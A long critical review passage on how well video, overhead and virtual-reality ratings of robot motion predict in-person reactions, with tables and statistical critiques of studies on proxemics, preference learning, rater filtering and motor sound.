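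In *VID2REAL HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared people's answers about a video with what other people did in the same situation. A four-legged robot walks up to a closed door and needs a passer-by to press the button that opens it. In one version it waits. In another it turns its head towards the passer-by, asks for help and looks back at the door. The researchers filmed these and two intermediate versions from the passer-by's viewpoint and showed all four to 385 people online. They then had 26 people encounter the robot at the same door, 13 for each of the two main versions.

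Participants rated the robot's social intelligence from 1 to 5. Online, the averages were 3.15 when it waited and 3.83 when it looked and asked. In person, they were 3.43 and 3.95. Looking and asking therefore scored higher in both settings, by similar amounts (0.68 points online and 0.52 in person). But with only 13 people per version, the confidence interval for the in-person difference runs from about zero to just over one point, so the study can't show that the two differences match.

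It also shows a risk in using video ratings to plan a live experiment. From the online results, Hauser and colleagues calculated that 22 people would give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting the effect in person. But each online viewer rated both versions, so the effect size calculated from those ratings left out the differences between people. In person, each participant encountered only one version, so those differences made the effect harder to detect. A standard calculation for two separate groups, using the online averages and standard deviations, gives about 60 people. The in-person result was only just significant (p = 0.047).

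Whether the robot waited or asked affected what people did far more than the online ratings suggested. Online viewers rated how well the person in the video represented what they would have done, which Hauser and colleagues used to measure willingness to help. The average rating was 3.37 out of 5 when the robot waited and 4.38 when it looked and asked. In person, 1 of 13 people opened the door when the robot waited, and 11 of 13 did when it looked and asked.

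The video ratings predicted which version of the robot would get more help, but not how often people would help the one that didn't ask. Only one person in 13 helped it, far fewer than its score of 3.37 suggests, even though the score is not a probability. This is probably because the online viewers were looking for what the robot needed and had as much time as they wanted, while a passer-by may not realise that a robot standing at a door needs anything. The people who encountered the robot were also younger, with an average age of 21, compared with 39 online.

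### Distance and perceived safety

Direct tests of distance and perceived safety mostly compare a real robot with a virtual one. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) had ten employees of a forklift manufacturer stand still while a driverless industrial truck steered around them. It approached at up to 1.6 metres per second and slowed to 0.8 before swerving. The workers experienced a close, a medium and a wide pass, both in person and in a virtual reality headset. They squeezed a trigger whenever they felt threatened and afterwards rated each pass on a five-point scale from "much too unsafe" to "much safer than necessary".

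| Pass | Trials with trigger pressed, real | Trials with trigger pressed, virtual | Average time pressed, real | Average time pressed, virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 75% | 90% | 3.8 s | 6.4 s |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 1.1 s | 1.8 s |
| Wide | 20% | 30% | 0.9 s | 2.4 s |

The close pass felt most threatening in both settings. The order of the medium and wide passes is less certain. In virtual reality, people pressed the trigger in fewer trials of the wide pass, but held it longer on average. These differences are small compared with the variation between the ten workers.

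Even these results don't settle whether virtual reality strengthens or weakens the effect of passing distance, because the answer depends on how one calculates the effect. People held the trigger 4 seconds longer for the close pass than for the wide one in virtual reality, and 2.9 seconds longer in reality. But the ratio of the close-pass time to the wide-pass time was smaller in virtual reality, at 2.7 to 1 compared with 4.2 to 1 in reality.

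The difference in the overall level of the safety ratings is clearer. Averaged over the three passes, they were 0.7 points lower in virtual reality. Participants also tended to say the virtual truck seemed closer and faster. Three said they felt less safe in virtual reality even though they knew nothing could hit them.

This affects the distances that Howey and colleagues recommend. When workers designed their own avoidance path, most had the truck pass 1.5 to 2 metres away. But they designed and tested these paths only in virtual reality, so that nothing would restrict their choice. If virtual trucks feel closer than real ones, the workers may have asked for more room than they would want on the factory floor. Consistent with this, the wide pass was typically rated 3 in virtual reality and 4 in reality, on a scale where higher numbers mean more safety than necessary.

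Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, also found that people preferred to stay farther from a virtual robot than from the real one, and that the virtual robot caused more discomfort. By contrast, participants in an experiment described in *Human-Robot Proxemics* kept distances similar to those in a real room, with an average minimum of 0.4 metres. They had a virtual body, which helps people judge distances. However, that comparison used the zones from personal space research, and the innermost zone is almost half a metre deep, so smaller differences could go unnoticed.

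The way researchers measure distance can make results for real and virtual robots differ. In *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (2024), people gestured to an approaching robot to stop. The physical robot halted about a second later, while the virtual one halted almost immediately. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 30 centimetres in that second, so people would seem to accept the real robot at a shorter distance even if they wanted the same distance from both.

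A similar problem arises on an ordinary screen. Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, sent 30 people on a tour of a small art gallery with a robot guide. Ten walked through a real room, ten wore a headset and ten used a screen and a gamepad. On the way to the first painting, they followed the robot at an average distance of 0.74 metres in the real room, 0.98 with the headset and 1.98 on the screen. In the screen group, people who had never used a gamepad stayed 2.24 metres behind, and the others 1.58. The gap between the screen and real-room groups shrank from 0.87 metres at the first painting to 0.12 at the fifth, probably because people learned to steer.

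Trust and engagement did not differ significantly between the three groups, although engagement averaged 5.20 out of 7 in the real room, 5.21 with the headset and 4.56 on the screen. The researchers estimated the power of the engagement test at 27 per cent, so it would miss a real difference of this size about three times out of four.

Ratings from a screen may be higher or lower than ratings given in person. The virtual truck felt less safe than the real one, but a weak comparison in *Safe Spot* suggests that people give lower safety ratings to a robot they have met in person. A researcher can't correct ratings from a screen by a fixed amount without a live comparison for the same robot and setting.

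None of these experiments had people rate real passes at several distances and then films of the same passes. The Hertfordshire pilot nearly did, but its robot always stopped about half a metre away. The corridor experiment by Neggers and colleagues would be a good starting point for such a comparison, because it already has live comfort ratings for a range of passing distances. Viewers could watch films taken from the walker's position. If they rated the closest passes lowest, but not as low as the walkers did, they would have the order right but underestimate how unpleasant a close pass is. If their ratings levelled off only at a greater distance than the walkers' did, a robot designed around their ratings would take wider detours than people in the corridor want. Repeating the live passes would show how much of any mismatch comes from people rating the same pass differently the second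 time.

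## How much does the viewpoint change the judgement?

Studies of robots that move among people often show the scene from above, because one picture then contains the robot, its route and everyone it passes. In *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), 70 people rated two-dimensional animations of a robot for smoothness, friendliness and unobtrusiveness. The argument for such animations is that they draw attention to speed and distance, which the study regards as the main signs of a robot's social intent. But people don't see robots this way in real life. Unobtrusiveness, for example, is hard to judge from an animation, because the study defines it as moving around without people noticing, and a person watching an animation of a robot is almost certain to notice it.

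### One pass seen from three positions

Agrawal and colleagues showed 24 people the same robot motions from three positions in virtual reality (VR). Two groups of three pedestrians walked towards each other while a robot drove between them. Participants saw each motion from above, from the position of the pedestrian closest to the robot as it passed (0.95 metres), and from the position of the group member farthest from the robot (2.53 metres). They only watched, and the pedestrians walked slowly, at 0.85 metres per second, to limit motion sickness.

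The robot moved in three ways. In two, it followed paths from different planners, one of which changed lanes earlier than the other. In the third, it followed the path with the early lane change, but about 2.5 metres from the participant it slowed to 60 per cent of its speed and nodded its head. After each of the nine combinations, participants rated on seven-point scales how sociable and how disturbing the robot seemed. The table shows the average ratings.

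| Rating and motion | From above | Nearest pedestrian | Farthest pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability, late lane change | 3.90 | 3.15 | 3.96 |
| Sociability, early lane change | 3.99 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Sociability, early lane change and nod | 3.99 | 4.48 | 4.71 |
| Disturbance, late lane change | 2.39 | 2.80 | 2.29 |
| Disturbance, early lane change | 2.31 | 2.51 | 1.92 |
| Disturbance, early lane change and nod | 2.07 | 2.91 | 2.47 |

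Averaged over the three motions, the disturbance rating was 2.74 from the nearest pedestrian's position and 2.26 from above. The difference was significant (p = 0.036), with a small to medium effect size of 0.45 standard deviations. The sociability rating was 3.71 from the nearest position and 3.96 from above, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.21).

The disturbance result supports the main claim in the paper's abstract, that a motion can be more disturbing at close range than from above. The abstract also describes the motions as "rated as sociable" from above, but those ratings were all about 4 out of 7, the midpoint of the scale. Raters found the robot slightly disturbing from above and a little more disturbing from the nearest position, where the ratings were still well below the midpoint.

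The paper also concludes that sociability scores collected from above are not valid for people on the ground. The sociability ratings don't establish this, because they did not differ significantly between the two views, but 24 people are too few to establish that the scores are valid. The claim that sociability is lowest at close range holds only compared with the farthest pedestrian's position (p < 0.001), where sociability averaged 4.22.

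The averages also hide much of the difference in sociability between the views, because the nod reversed it. Sociability was 0.75 and 0.49 points lower from the nearest position than from above for the two motions without the nod, but 0.49 points higher with it. The nod made no difference to sociability from above, perhaps because it was hard to see, but it raised the rating by almost a point at close range.

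The nod had the opposite effect on the disturbance result. The difference between the nearest position and the overhead view was 0.84 points with the nod, but 0.41 and 0.20 for the two plain motions. So for ordinary driving, the overhead view may misrepresent sociability more than disturbance, although the significance tests suggest the reverse. Agrawal and colleagues don't report a test of the two plain motions alone. The effect of the nod also can't be separated from that of slowing down, so the lower speed may explain part of the gain in sociability.

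Ratings of disturbance also differed significantly between the nearest and farthest pedestrians' positions, with an effect size of 0.48. The nearest position differed from the overhead view by about as much, while the farthest position and the overhead view gave almost the same result. The ratings may therefore have depended on how close the robot came to the rater rather than on whether she saw it from above or at eye level. A first-person video filmed from the least affected person's position has the same weakness as an overhead one. To find out how a motion feels to everyone in a group, a researcher needs a view from each person's position, or at least from that of the person the robot passes most closely.

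An engineer choosing between two planners needs to know whether the viewpoint changes how differently people rate them. From the nearest position, the early lane change scored 0.35 points higher for sociability than the late one (p = 0.009, uncorrected for multiple tests). From above, the difference was only 0.09 points. Both paths had nearly the same clearance and differed mainly in timing, which is easy to see from above, so raters may have noticed the difference from there without caring about it. But the study didn't test whether the preference for the early lane change was weaker from above, and it used only one path of each kind.

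People who had said before the experiment that they would feel uneasy interacting with robots gave lower sociability ratings. This attitude explained 39 per cent of the variation in sociability ratings between participants, but was not significantly related to disturbance.

### The same choice on three displays

Robots that learn from people's preferences usually need people to choose between motions instead of rating them. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked whether people choose differently when they see the same pair of motions in VR, in an overhead video and in a first-person video. Each of 31 participants compared 25 pairs on all three displays, which gave 2,325 choices.

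The scene was a simulated open space with boxes, a small wheeled robot and one person standing still. Both motions in a pair had the same start and goal, and the researchers removed any that led to a collision. In VR, participants stood where the person in the scene stood and could look around. The first-person video showed the scene from the same spot, with a camera that followed the robot. The overhead video showed the whole path, with a wooden mannequin in the person's place. Participants saw the two motions one after the other, couldn't replay them and had to choose one. The order of the three displays and the order of the pairs were random.

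On average, participants made the same choice in VR and the overhead video for 69.2 per cent of pairs, in VR and the first-person video for 68.6 per cent, and in the two videos for 67.0 per cent. Random choices would match for 50 per cent of pairs. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the display and that researchers should not mix displays when they collect choices.

The advice is sensible, but the agreement figures don't show how much of the change was due to the display. No participant saw the same pair twice on the same display, so there is no measure of how often they would have changed their minds anyway. Suppose a rater has a settled preference for each pair but chooses in line with it only 81 per cent of the time, because her attention lapses or some pairs are nearly tied. Her choices on two occasions will then match about 69 per cent of the time, even if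 the display has no effect.

In a different task, described in the next section, raters repeated their choice for 79 per cent of the pairs they saw twice. If raters were equally consistent here, the display would have lowered agreement by about ten percentage points. Under the same simple model, it would have reversed the settled preference for roughly one pair in six. If the raters were less consistent, the estimate could fall to zero.

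The three figures are also nearly equal, which is hard to explain if the viewpoint had a large effect. VR and the first-person video showed the scene from the same place, yet choices in those two matched no more often than choices in VR and the overhead video. Perhaps the loss of depth and the narrower field of view on a screen matter as much as the move to an overhead camera. Or most of the disagreement may have been ordinary inconsistency, which would affect every comparison equally.

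De Heuvel and colleagues also point to considerable differences between participants. But with only 25 pairs per participant, chance alone would give agreement rates a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 9.6 for agreement between VR and the overhead video, so those differences could be almost entirely chance. It was 14.2 for agreement between the two videos, which suggests that some people's choices depended on the camera more than others' did.

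When participants changed their choice between viewpoints, they tended to choose shorter and straighter paths on the screens than in VR, and the robot sometimes passed closer to the person on these paths. They also chose straighter paths in the overhead video than in the first-person one. These differences are plausible because an overhead view makes a detour obvious, while VR shows the robot at its full size and actual distance.

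If people changed their choices at random and equally often on every display, they would switch towards the shorter path as often as away from it, so a consistent direction would be evidence that the display matters. But the researchers chose not to test whether these differences were significant, because they hadn't controlled how the two motions in a pair differed. A short path often passes closer to a person standing near the direct route, so people who chose it on a screen may have wanted a quick robot and paid no attention to how close it came to the person.

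Even if most disagreements between VR and screen choices go in the same direction, there could be two explanations. People may want different things on a screen, or they may want the same things and make more mistakes. For example, if most people prefer the wider path but choose carelessly more often on a screen, most disagreements will come from people who chose the wide path in VR and the narrow one on the screen. Collecting more choices per pair would average out careless mistakes, but it would not correct a preference that the display had shifted.

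Participants were more confident in their evaluations in VR than with either video, and they said VR gave them a clearer sense of the space than the first-person video did. About 81 per cent ranked VR first for usefulness. The first-person video came last, although it has the same viewpoint as VR, so participants evidently valued something besides the viewpoint. They also found VR more fun and less boring, which may have influenced the rankings. Their greater confidence doesn't show that their choices in VR were closer to what they would want from a real robot.

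### Robots trained on each set of choices

De Heuvel and colleagues then trained a reward function on the choices from each display and used it to train a robot in simulation. The learned reward had a weight of 0.2, and a reward written by an engineer had a weight of 0.8. The engineer's reward favoured reaching the goal quickly and penalised collisions, loops and jerk. They also trained a baseline robot on the engineer's reward alone. The table gives averages over 1,000 random scenes. A smaller area under the path means a more direct route.

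| Choices used in training | Clearance | Path length | Time | Area under path | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 9.6 s | 2.2 m² | 5.8% |
| Overhead video | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 9.7 s | 1.8 m² | 5.8% |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 11.0 s | 3.4 m² | 4.9% |
| None (baseline) | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 9.8 s | 2.1 m² | 5.2% |

The robot trained on overhead choices kept 13 centimetres less clearance than the one trained on VR choices and took the most direct routes, which matches the direction of the disagreements. It also came 5 centimetres closer to people than the baseline. If clearance is the measure, this contradicts the paper's general statement that learning from preferences improved navigation around people.

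When participants' choices differed between VR and the videos, they tended to choose shorter and straighter paths in the videos. Yet the robot trained on choices from the first-person videos took longer and less direct routes than the one trained on VR choices. Either the pairs on which choices differed were a poor guide to what the reward function learned from all 25 pairs, or the training itself introduced differences.

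The second explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning can produce different behaviour from the same data when the random starting point changes. The study reports only one robot per display. Averaging over 1,000 scenes measures that robot's behaviour precisely, but it doesn't show whether a second robot trained on the same choices would also keep 1.20 metres away. To attribute the 13 centimetres to the display, the researchers would have to train several robots on each set of choices and compare the groups. The differences in collisions are too small to rank even these particular robots, because chance could explain the gap between 5.8 and 4.9 per cent of 1,000 runs.

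It is also unclear whether anyone would feel the difference. In the corridor experiment by Neggers and colleagues, comfort had largely levelled off by 90 centimetres, so a person passed at 1.20 metres would probably be about as comfortable as one passed at 1.33. But even if the average distance is comfortable, some passes may be very close, and these cause most of the discomfort. The share of runs in which the robot came within, say, 80 centimetres would better test whether choices made from an overhead view make a robot less pleasant to meet.

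The VR result also may not show what people want from a real robot. Li and colleagues found that participants preferred a real robot to come closer than a virtual one, and that results were consistent across more and less familiar virtual rooms. A more familiar room would therefore probably not correct the bias. If the same bias affected the choices in VR, the robot trained on them may keep more distance than people want from a real one.

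Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, kept the viewpoint roughly constant but varied whether the setting was real or simulated and whether people took part or watched. Forty people followed a robot around a real laboratory, and 40 steered an avatar through a simulated copy of it on a computer screen. Another 80 watched videos recorded from the viewpoint of someone in one of these groups. Neither simulation nor watching instead of taking part had a significant overall effect on discomfort. In the task of following the robot, participants and viewers together rated it as slightly more competent in the real laboratory than in the simulation (4.85 against 4.55 out of 7). In a second task, in which the robot guided people to artworks, those who took part rated it higher than those who watched (5.56 against 5.20).

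These small differences are only weak evidence that the medium matters little once the viewpoint is right. Average discomfort was only about 2 out of 7 because the robot behaved well throughout, so the videos had little discomfort to convey. The people in the real room were also recruited through flyers and word of mouth, while everyone else took part online. A fairer test of discomfort would include some motions that people in the room clearly dislike.

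### Guessing how someone else felt

Outside observers can say what they think of a robot's motion, or they can try to work out what the person beside the robot thought of it. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, tested the second using SEAN Together, a set of recordings of 60 people in VR headsets following a robot through a virtual warehouse. The robot alternated between driving towards the destination for 40 seconds and either spinning on the spot or heading the wrong way for 20 seconds. Shortly before and after each change, the simulation paused and the follower rated the robot from 1 to 5 on how competent it was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were.

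The researchers then took two moments from each follower's session and showed the eight seconds before each one to 100 observers online. Each clip had three versions, and ten observers judged each version. The first was a moving map centred on the robot, showing the follower, the direction of the follower's gaze, other pedestrians, obstacles and the destination. The second was an animated face that reproduced the follower's expressions, and the third combined the two. Observers predicted the follower's ratings and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

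The table gives the results for the map and face together. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when observers miss a rating or predict it wrongly. For the good-or-bad version, the researchers merged the five ratings into two categories, poor performance and everything else.

| What the follower rated | Exactly right | Average error, in points | F1, exact rating | F1, good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
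| Competence | 42% | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Surprise | 32% | 1.12 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Clarity of intention | 41% | 1.07 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Random guesses were exactly right about 20 per cent of the time and missed by 1.7 to 1.8 points on average. Observers therefore learned something from the clips, but they were typically about a point off on a five-point scale. Most of the information came from the map. When observers saw only the face, they were no better than chance at guessing the exact rating on any of the three questions. Adding the face to the map significantly reduced the error only for clarity of intention.

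The good-or-bad scores look much better, partly because there were only two categories to choose from. The study gives no chance level for them, so they don't show how much the observers knew. The robot's mistakes were also obvious. It is much easier to tell that a follower disliked a robot spinning on the spot than to tell whether a pass felt too close. None of the ratings concerned comfort or perceived safety.

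Observers agreed with one another more than might be expected from their errors. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.67 for competence, 0.54 for surprise and 0.68 for clarity of intention. The observers therefore probably shared some of their errors, and adding more observers of the same clips wouldn't correct those errors.

One such error may come from the map, which showed observers the destination from the start, while the followers did not know where they were going and had to look for a red cross on the floor. When the robot set off the wrong way, an observer could see the mistake at once, but a follower might have thought everything was fine. This matters most for clarity of intention, because judging it when the goal is already known is closer to judging predictability than legibility. Hiding the destination from half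 of the observers would show how much it affects their judgements.

Computer models given the same map and face predicted competence ratings more accurately than the observers did. The best model, trained on other ratings from the same study, predicted the exact rating for 52 per cent of the clips, against 42 per cent for the observers. The map and face therefore contained enough information for a better prediction, so some of the observers' errors must have come from how they interpreted it. For example, they had no chance to learn how harshly followers in this study tended to rate a robot. For clarity of intention, the best model given the map and face was no more accurate than the observers.

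The experiment can't show how much of the error was due to the viewpoint. Observers never saw the scene through the follower's eyes, so there is no first-person result to compare with the map result. Even a second follower with an identical view might have given a different rating, because people disagree about what counts as competent or surprising. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show new people the same eight seconds in VR, and ask some to give their own rating and others to predict the original follower's.

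*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts when a follower will find the robot incompetent and suggests a better motion. The researchers showed 80 online raters overhead videos of original and altered motions, and the raters again had to guess how competent the follower thought the robot was. In ten scenes where the model had correctly predicted a low rating, the average guess was 1.96 out of 5 for the original motion and 3.59 for the altered one.

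No follower experienced the altered motions. Diehl and colleagues changed the robot's path but left the follower and pedestrians moving as before, so in some videos the robot drew away from the person it was supposed to guide. In one scene, it headed for a wall. The 83 per cent increase therefore reflects what people watching from above think a follower would feel. The researchers suggest repeating the test in VR, where followers could rate the altered motions themselves.

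Another ten scenes allow a rough check of the online raters against real followers. In these scenes, the model had predicted a low competence rating, but the follower had given the robot a 4 or 5. The online raters' average guess for these original motions was 2.69, so they agreed more with the model than with the followers. Diehl and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can find motions that an average user would want improved. The model and the raters could equally have made the same mistake, because the model ignores walls and pedestrians and tends to favour direct movement towards a goal that the raters could also see. The researchers also chose these scenes because the follower's rating contradicted the model, so the sample may over-represent followers who rated unusually generously.

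## What do people look for in a recorded motion, and what do they miss?

Even with a well-placed camera, raters may pay attention to only part of what a robot does, and video doesn't show everything that matters. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people aged 19 to 28 chose between videos of a simulated robot arm, then explained their choices while watching a recording of their screen. The arm picked up one of six cans from a table and put it in a bin. Each person compared 36 pairs of motions in about 15 minutes.

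### What raters compare

All 12 put either safety or efficiency first. Under safety, they considered whether anything collided, how close the can came to the table's edge and how hard any contact was. Under efficiency, they considered speed, path length, time and power use. They were less systematic about how well the arm moved, although six mentioned smoothness, five the angle of the can and five how the gripper grasped it.

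Nobody stood near this arm, so "safety" mostly meant the safety of the cans, the table and the robot. The interviews therefore don't show how people would weigh a passer-by's comfort against a quick delivery.

Some participants changed their criteria as they went along. One first thought the robot must never knock over a can, because it might then be unable to pick it up. When he saw the arm push a can down and grab it anyway, he reconsidered how much collisions mattered. Others couldn't say whether a path was long because they didn't yet know how long the paths usually were. An attentive rater may therefore later contradict an early choice because she has learned what the robot can do.

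Participants said they would consider contact force and power use if given the figures, but they couldn't see either in the videos. One participant also missed a minor collision between the can and the table, which they could have noticed on a second viewing.

### What raters overlook

In the main experiment, 42 new participants each compared 105 pairs of motions. Half of them saw each pair only as two videos side by side. Afterwards, the researchers went through 11 features with this group and counted how many people had overlooked each one.

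| Feature | Raters who overlooked it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Power use | 18 |
| Contact force | 14 |
| Angle between can and gripper | 8 |
| Speed | 7 |
| Smoothness of speed | 7 |
| Grasp position | 7 |
| Path length | 6 |
| Time | 6 |
| Distance | 2 |
| Smoothness of path | 2 |
| Collisions | 0 |

These are people's own accounts, and some seem to overstate what they noticed. Seven raters said they had noticed contact force, which the videos don't show. They may have guessed it from how the cans moved. The zero for collisions means that everyone looked for them, but raters may still have missed some.

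A third of the raters overlooked speed and a third overlooked how smoothly the speed changed, although both were visible. Only two overlooked the smoothness of the path. The numbers are small, but they fit the result of the experiment by Schulz and colleagues, in which people clearing away cups rated a robot much the same whether or not it eased into its movements. Raters may notice where a robot goes more readily than how its speed changes.

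### Do measurements make raters more consistent?

The other 21 participants used the FARPLS system, which adds information to the two videos. Buttons let them jump to key frames, such as a collision or the highest point of the can's path. A chart shows each motion's most unusual feature and how far it lies from the average. The system also chooses the order of the pairs, starting with pairs whose motions differ a lot.

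Both groups saw ten of their pairs a second time. Raters with plain videos repeated their choice for 79 per cent of these pairs, and raters with FARPLS for 89 per cent (p = 0.005). The FARPLS group spent about 16 seconds on each pair, compared with 12 for the other group. The clips lasted up to 8 seconds, so many raters with plain videos probably watched a pair once and decided.

The measurements may not explain the whole difference between the groups. After each repeated pair, FARPLS praised raters who had given the same answer and advised the others to take a break if they needed one. Unlike the other group, these raters therefore had a reason to remember their earlier answers. FARPLS also showed very different motions first, which probably made its early repeats easier. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test each part of the system on its own.

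Some of the extra consistency may also come from raters who simply chose the motion with the better value on the chart. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a robot on the choices, so their experiment doesn't show whether the extra consistency would have improved its behaviour.

Two-thirds of the plain-video group ignored contact force, but the group's confidence was not significantly different from that of the FARPLS group (4.81 versus 5.29 out of 7). When asked whether they might have overlooked important details, both groups averaged about 4, the midpoint. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people don't know whether they have overlooked something. But answers varied widely, so the average may also combine people who were sure they had with people who were sure they hadn't.

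Lyu and colleagues also suspect that raters were overconfident, but group averages can't establish this, because an average confidence of 4.81 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy. Comparing each rater's confidence with her self-consistency would be better evidence, although ten repeats measure self-consistency only roughly. If every plain-video rater had the same underlying consistency of 79 per cent, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 15 points, so most of the apparent difference between careful and careless raters could be due to chance.

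### Which raters to keep

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) asked 49 people to score overhead videos of a robot moving among people indoors. Most of the motions came from simulators. Each video came with a sentence about the robot's task, for example that it was carrying samples of a deadly virus. Raters moved a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good").

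Every survey included the same 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. The researchers dropped the 15 people who didn't answer all the control questions, which left 34. They then measured how consistent each remaining person's answers were and how closely they agreed with the group's, using weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

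The researchers took the group's opinion on each control question to be the average score from raters whose self-consistency was above 0.4. They dropped anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.1 or whose agreement with this average was below 0.2, which removed another 12 people and left 22. In all, they excluded more than half of the raters and about a third of the 6,481 ratings, keeping 4,402.

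The self-consistency threshold is low because five repeated questions give a very rough estimate. Someone who moved the slider at random would score above 0.1 about two times in five, so the filter depends heavily on agreement with the group.

A filter that drops raters whose kappa with the group is low can also drop people who sincerely disagree. Suppose the control questions show four passes, one for each combination of quick or slow and close or wide. Most raters care only about speed and give the quick passes 0.8 and the slow ones 0.4. Another rater cares only about distance and gives the wide passes 0.8 and the close ones 0.4. Even if she repeated every score exactly, her kappa with the group would be 0, and the filter would drop her as it would someone who answered at random.

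Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues say the procedure filters out "erratic and atypical ratings". Erratic ratings carry little information about anyone's preferences, but atypical ones may accurately reflect what a minority wants. Such minorities exist among people judging robots. *Robots Have Been Seen and Not Heard* (Allen, Drummond and Kulić, 2024) describes an experiment by Moore and colleagues in which each person's preferences among motor sounds were consistent but differed from other people's.

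The number of excluded raters doesn't show how many were careless and how many had unusual preferences. Filtering by agreement will make the remaining ratings look more reliable in either case. If it removes people who find close passes frightening, the average will understate how much close passes bother people. Repeating more questions would help identify raters who disagree with the group but answer consistently.

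### A metric learned from 22 raters

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used the remaining ratings to train a neural network, SN26, that scores a robot's whole trajectory. They tested it on 211 trajectories left out of training and compared it with measures that engineers calculate directly. The table shows how closely SN26 and these measures followed the raters' scores. Ordinary correlation is high when two quantities rise together along a straight line, while rank correlation compares only the order of their values.

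| Measure | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.415 | −0.420 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Intrusions within 0.4 m of people | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Path efficiency | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| Total change of heading | 0.049 | 0.035 |
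| Smallest distance to a person | 0.009 | 0.397 |

Clearance appears unrelated to the scores when measured by ordinary correlation, but it is one of the better measures by rank correlation. This would be expected if raters dislike close passes but stop caring about distance once the robot is far enough away. Comfort ratings in the corridor study by Neggers and colleagues also levelled off as distance increased.

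SN26 has an advantage in this comparison because it combines many of the other measures and was trained on scores from the same raters, while each of the other measures is tested alone. A fairer comparison would be with a simple formula that combines the same measures and is fitted to the same ratings. The test also shows only that SN26 can predict how these 22 people would score new motions. Its correlation with the scores of a new group, including people the filter would have dropped, could be lower.

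When the researchers removed groups of inputs and retrained the network, its accuracy fell most without the information about collisions, intrusions into people's space or success in reaching the goal. These resemble the safety and efficiency criteria from the interviews. Removing speed and acceleration made little difference, but the network could still infer speed from the robot's changing position. Raters evidently did respond to speed, since SN26 gave robots moving at 0.2 metres per second scores close to zero when the task was to find a fire extinguisher.

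The data format has no entry for the robot's mass, the force of a contact or the noise of the motors. The researchers also deliberately left out three-dimensional shapes for now, so a knee-high robot and a human-sized one can have identical entries. SN26 can therefore learn about these properties only through features that correlate with them.

### What a recording leaves out

Raters can't base a judgement on a property that the recording doesn't convey, although they may infer it from something else.

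| Property | What remains in an ordinary recording |
|---|---|
| Contact force | The contact itself and anything it visibly moves |
| Mass | The robot's bulk and the way it moves |
| Power use | Almost nothing |
| Motor sound | Nothing in a silent clip; otherwise a sound at whatever volume the viewer chooses |
| Depth | Distances across the picture, but few clues to distances towards or away from the camera |
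| Real speed | Speed compared with other things in the picture, if the clip plays at the right rate |
| Real size | Size compared with familiar objects |

People infer an object's mass from how a robot moves it. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) reports that people thought an object was lighter when a robot moved it faster (p < 0.0001), while pausing had no apparent effect.

A load looks lighter to raters when the robot carrying it moves faster. This inference is sensible for human movers, who tend to carry heavy things slowly, but a strong robot can carry a heavy load just as fast as a light one. The inference could also mislead raters about danger, because a robot with a given load hits harder when it moves faster.

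This result concerns the weight of a carried object, not the force of a collision. To test force directly, researchers could film contacts with known peak forces and ask people which contact was more forceful. One participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues saw the need for force measurements and suggested grading collisions by severity, since they range from harmless to seriously damaging.

### Motor sound

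Allen and colleagues tested what people miss when they watch a robot without sound. They showed 182 people 20-second videos of five robots, including a drone, a four-legged robot and the humanoid Pepper. About half heard the robots' motors, and the others watched with the sound off.

Higher ratings were better on all four seven-point scales. With sound, ratings of how the robot made people feel fell from 4.95 to 4.51, and willingness to share a space with it fell from 4.32 to 3.80. People also expected the robot to distract them more, and ratings on that scale fell from 3.48 to 3.03. They liked the robots slightly less, but this difference was not significant.

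The reported analysis seems to treat the 858 ratings as independent, although each person rated about five robots, so it overstates the evidence. If one person's ratings of different robots correlate at 0.5, the test statistic for people's feelings falls from 4.3 to about 2.5, which would still be significant. The silent videos also lacked the room's background noise, so motor noise may not explain the whole difference.

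Sound lowered the ratings of the different robots by roughly similar amounts. Silent videos may therefore be good enough for ranking robots that are about equally noisy, even though they make every robot seem more pleasant. They would not reliably show whether people want a drone in their office, or which of two motions people prefer when one is louder.

Smith and Kennedy (2025), in *The Role of Consequential and Functional Sound in Human–Robot Interaction*, repeated the comparison with a real robot arm. Forty-eight people watched it move objects for a minute, either in the room or on a monitor. Half of each group heard the motors, and the rest of the in-room group wore noise-cancelling headphones. Hearing the motors did not worsen people's impressions of the robot.

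This result may still be consistent with the online one. The effect on feelings in the online study was about 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment with 24 people hearing the motors and 24 not hearing them would detect an effect of that size only about one time in six. This arm's motors may also sound less unpleasant than a drone's rotors.

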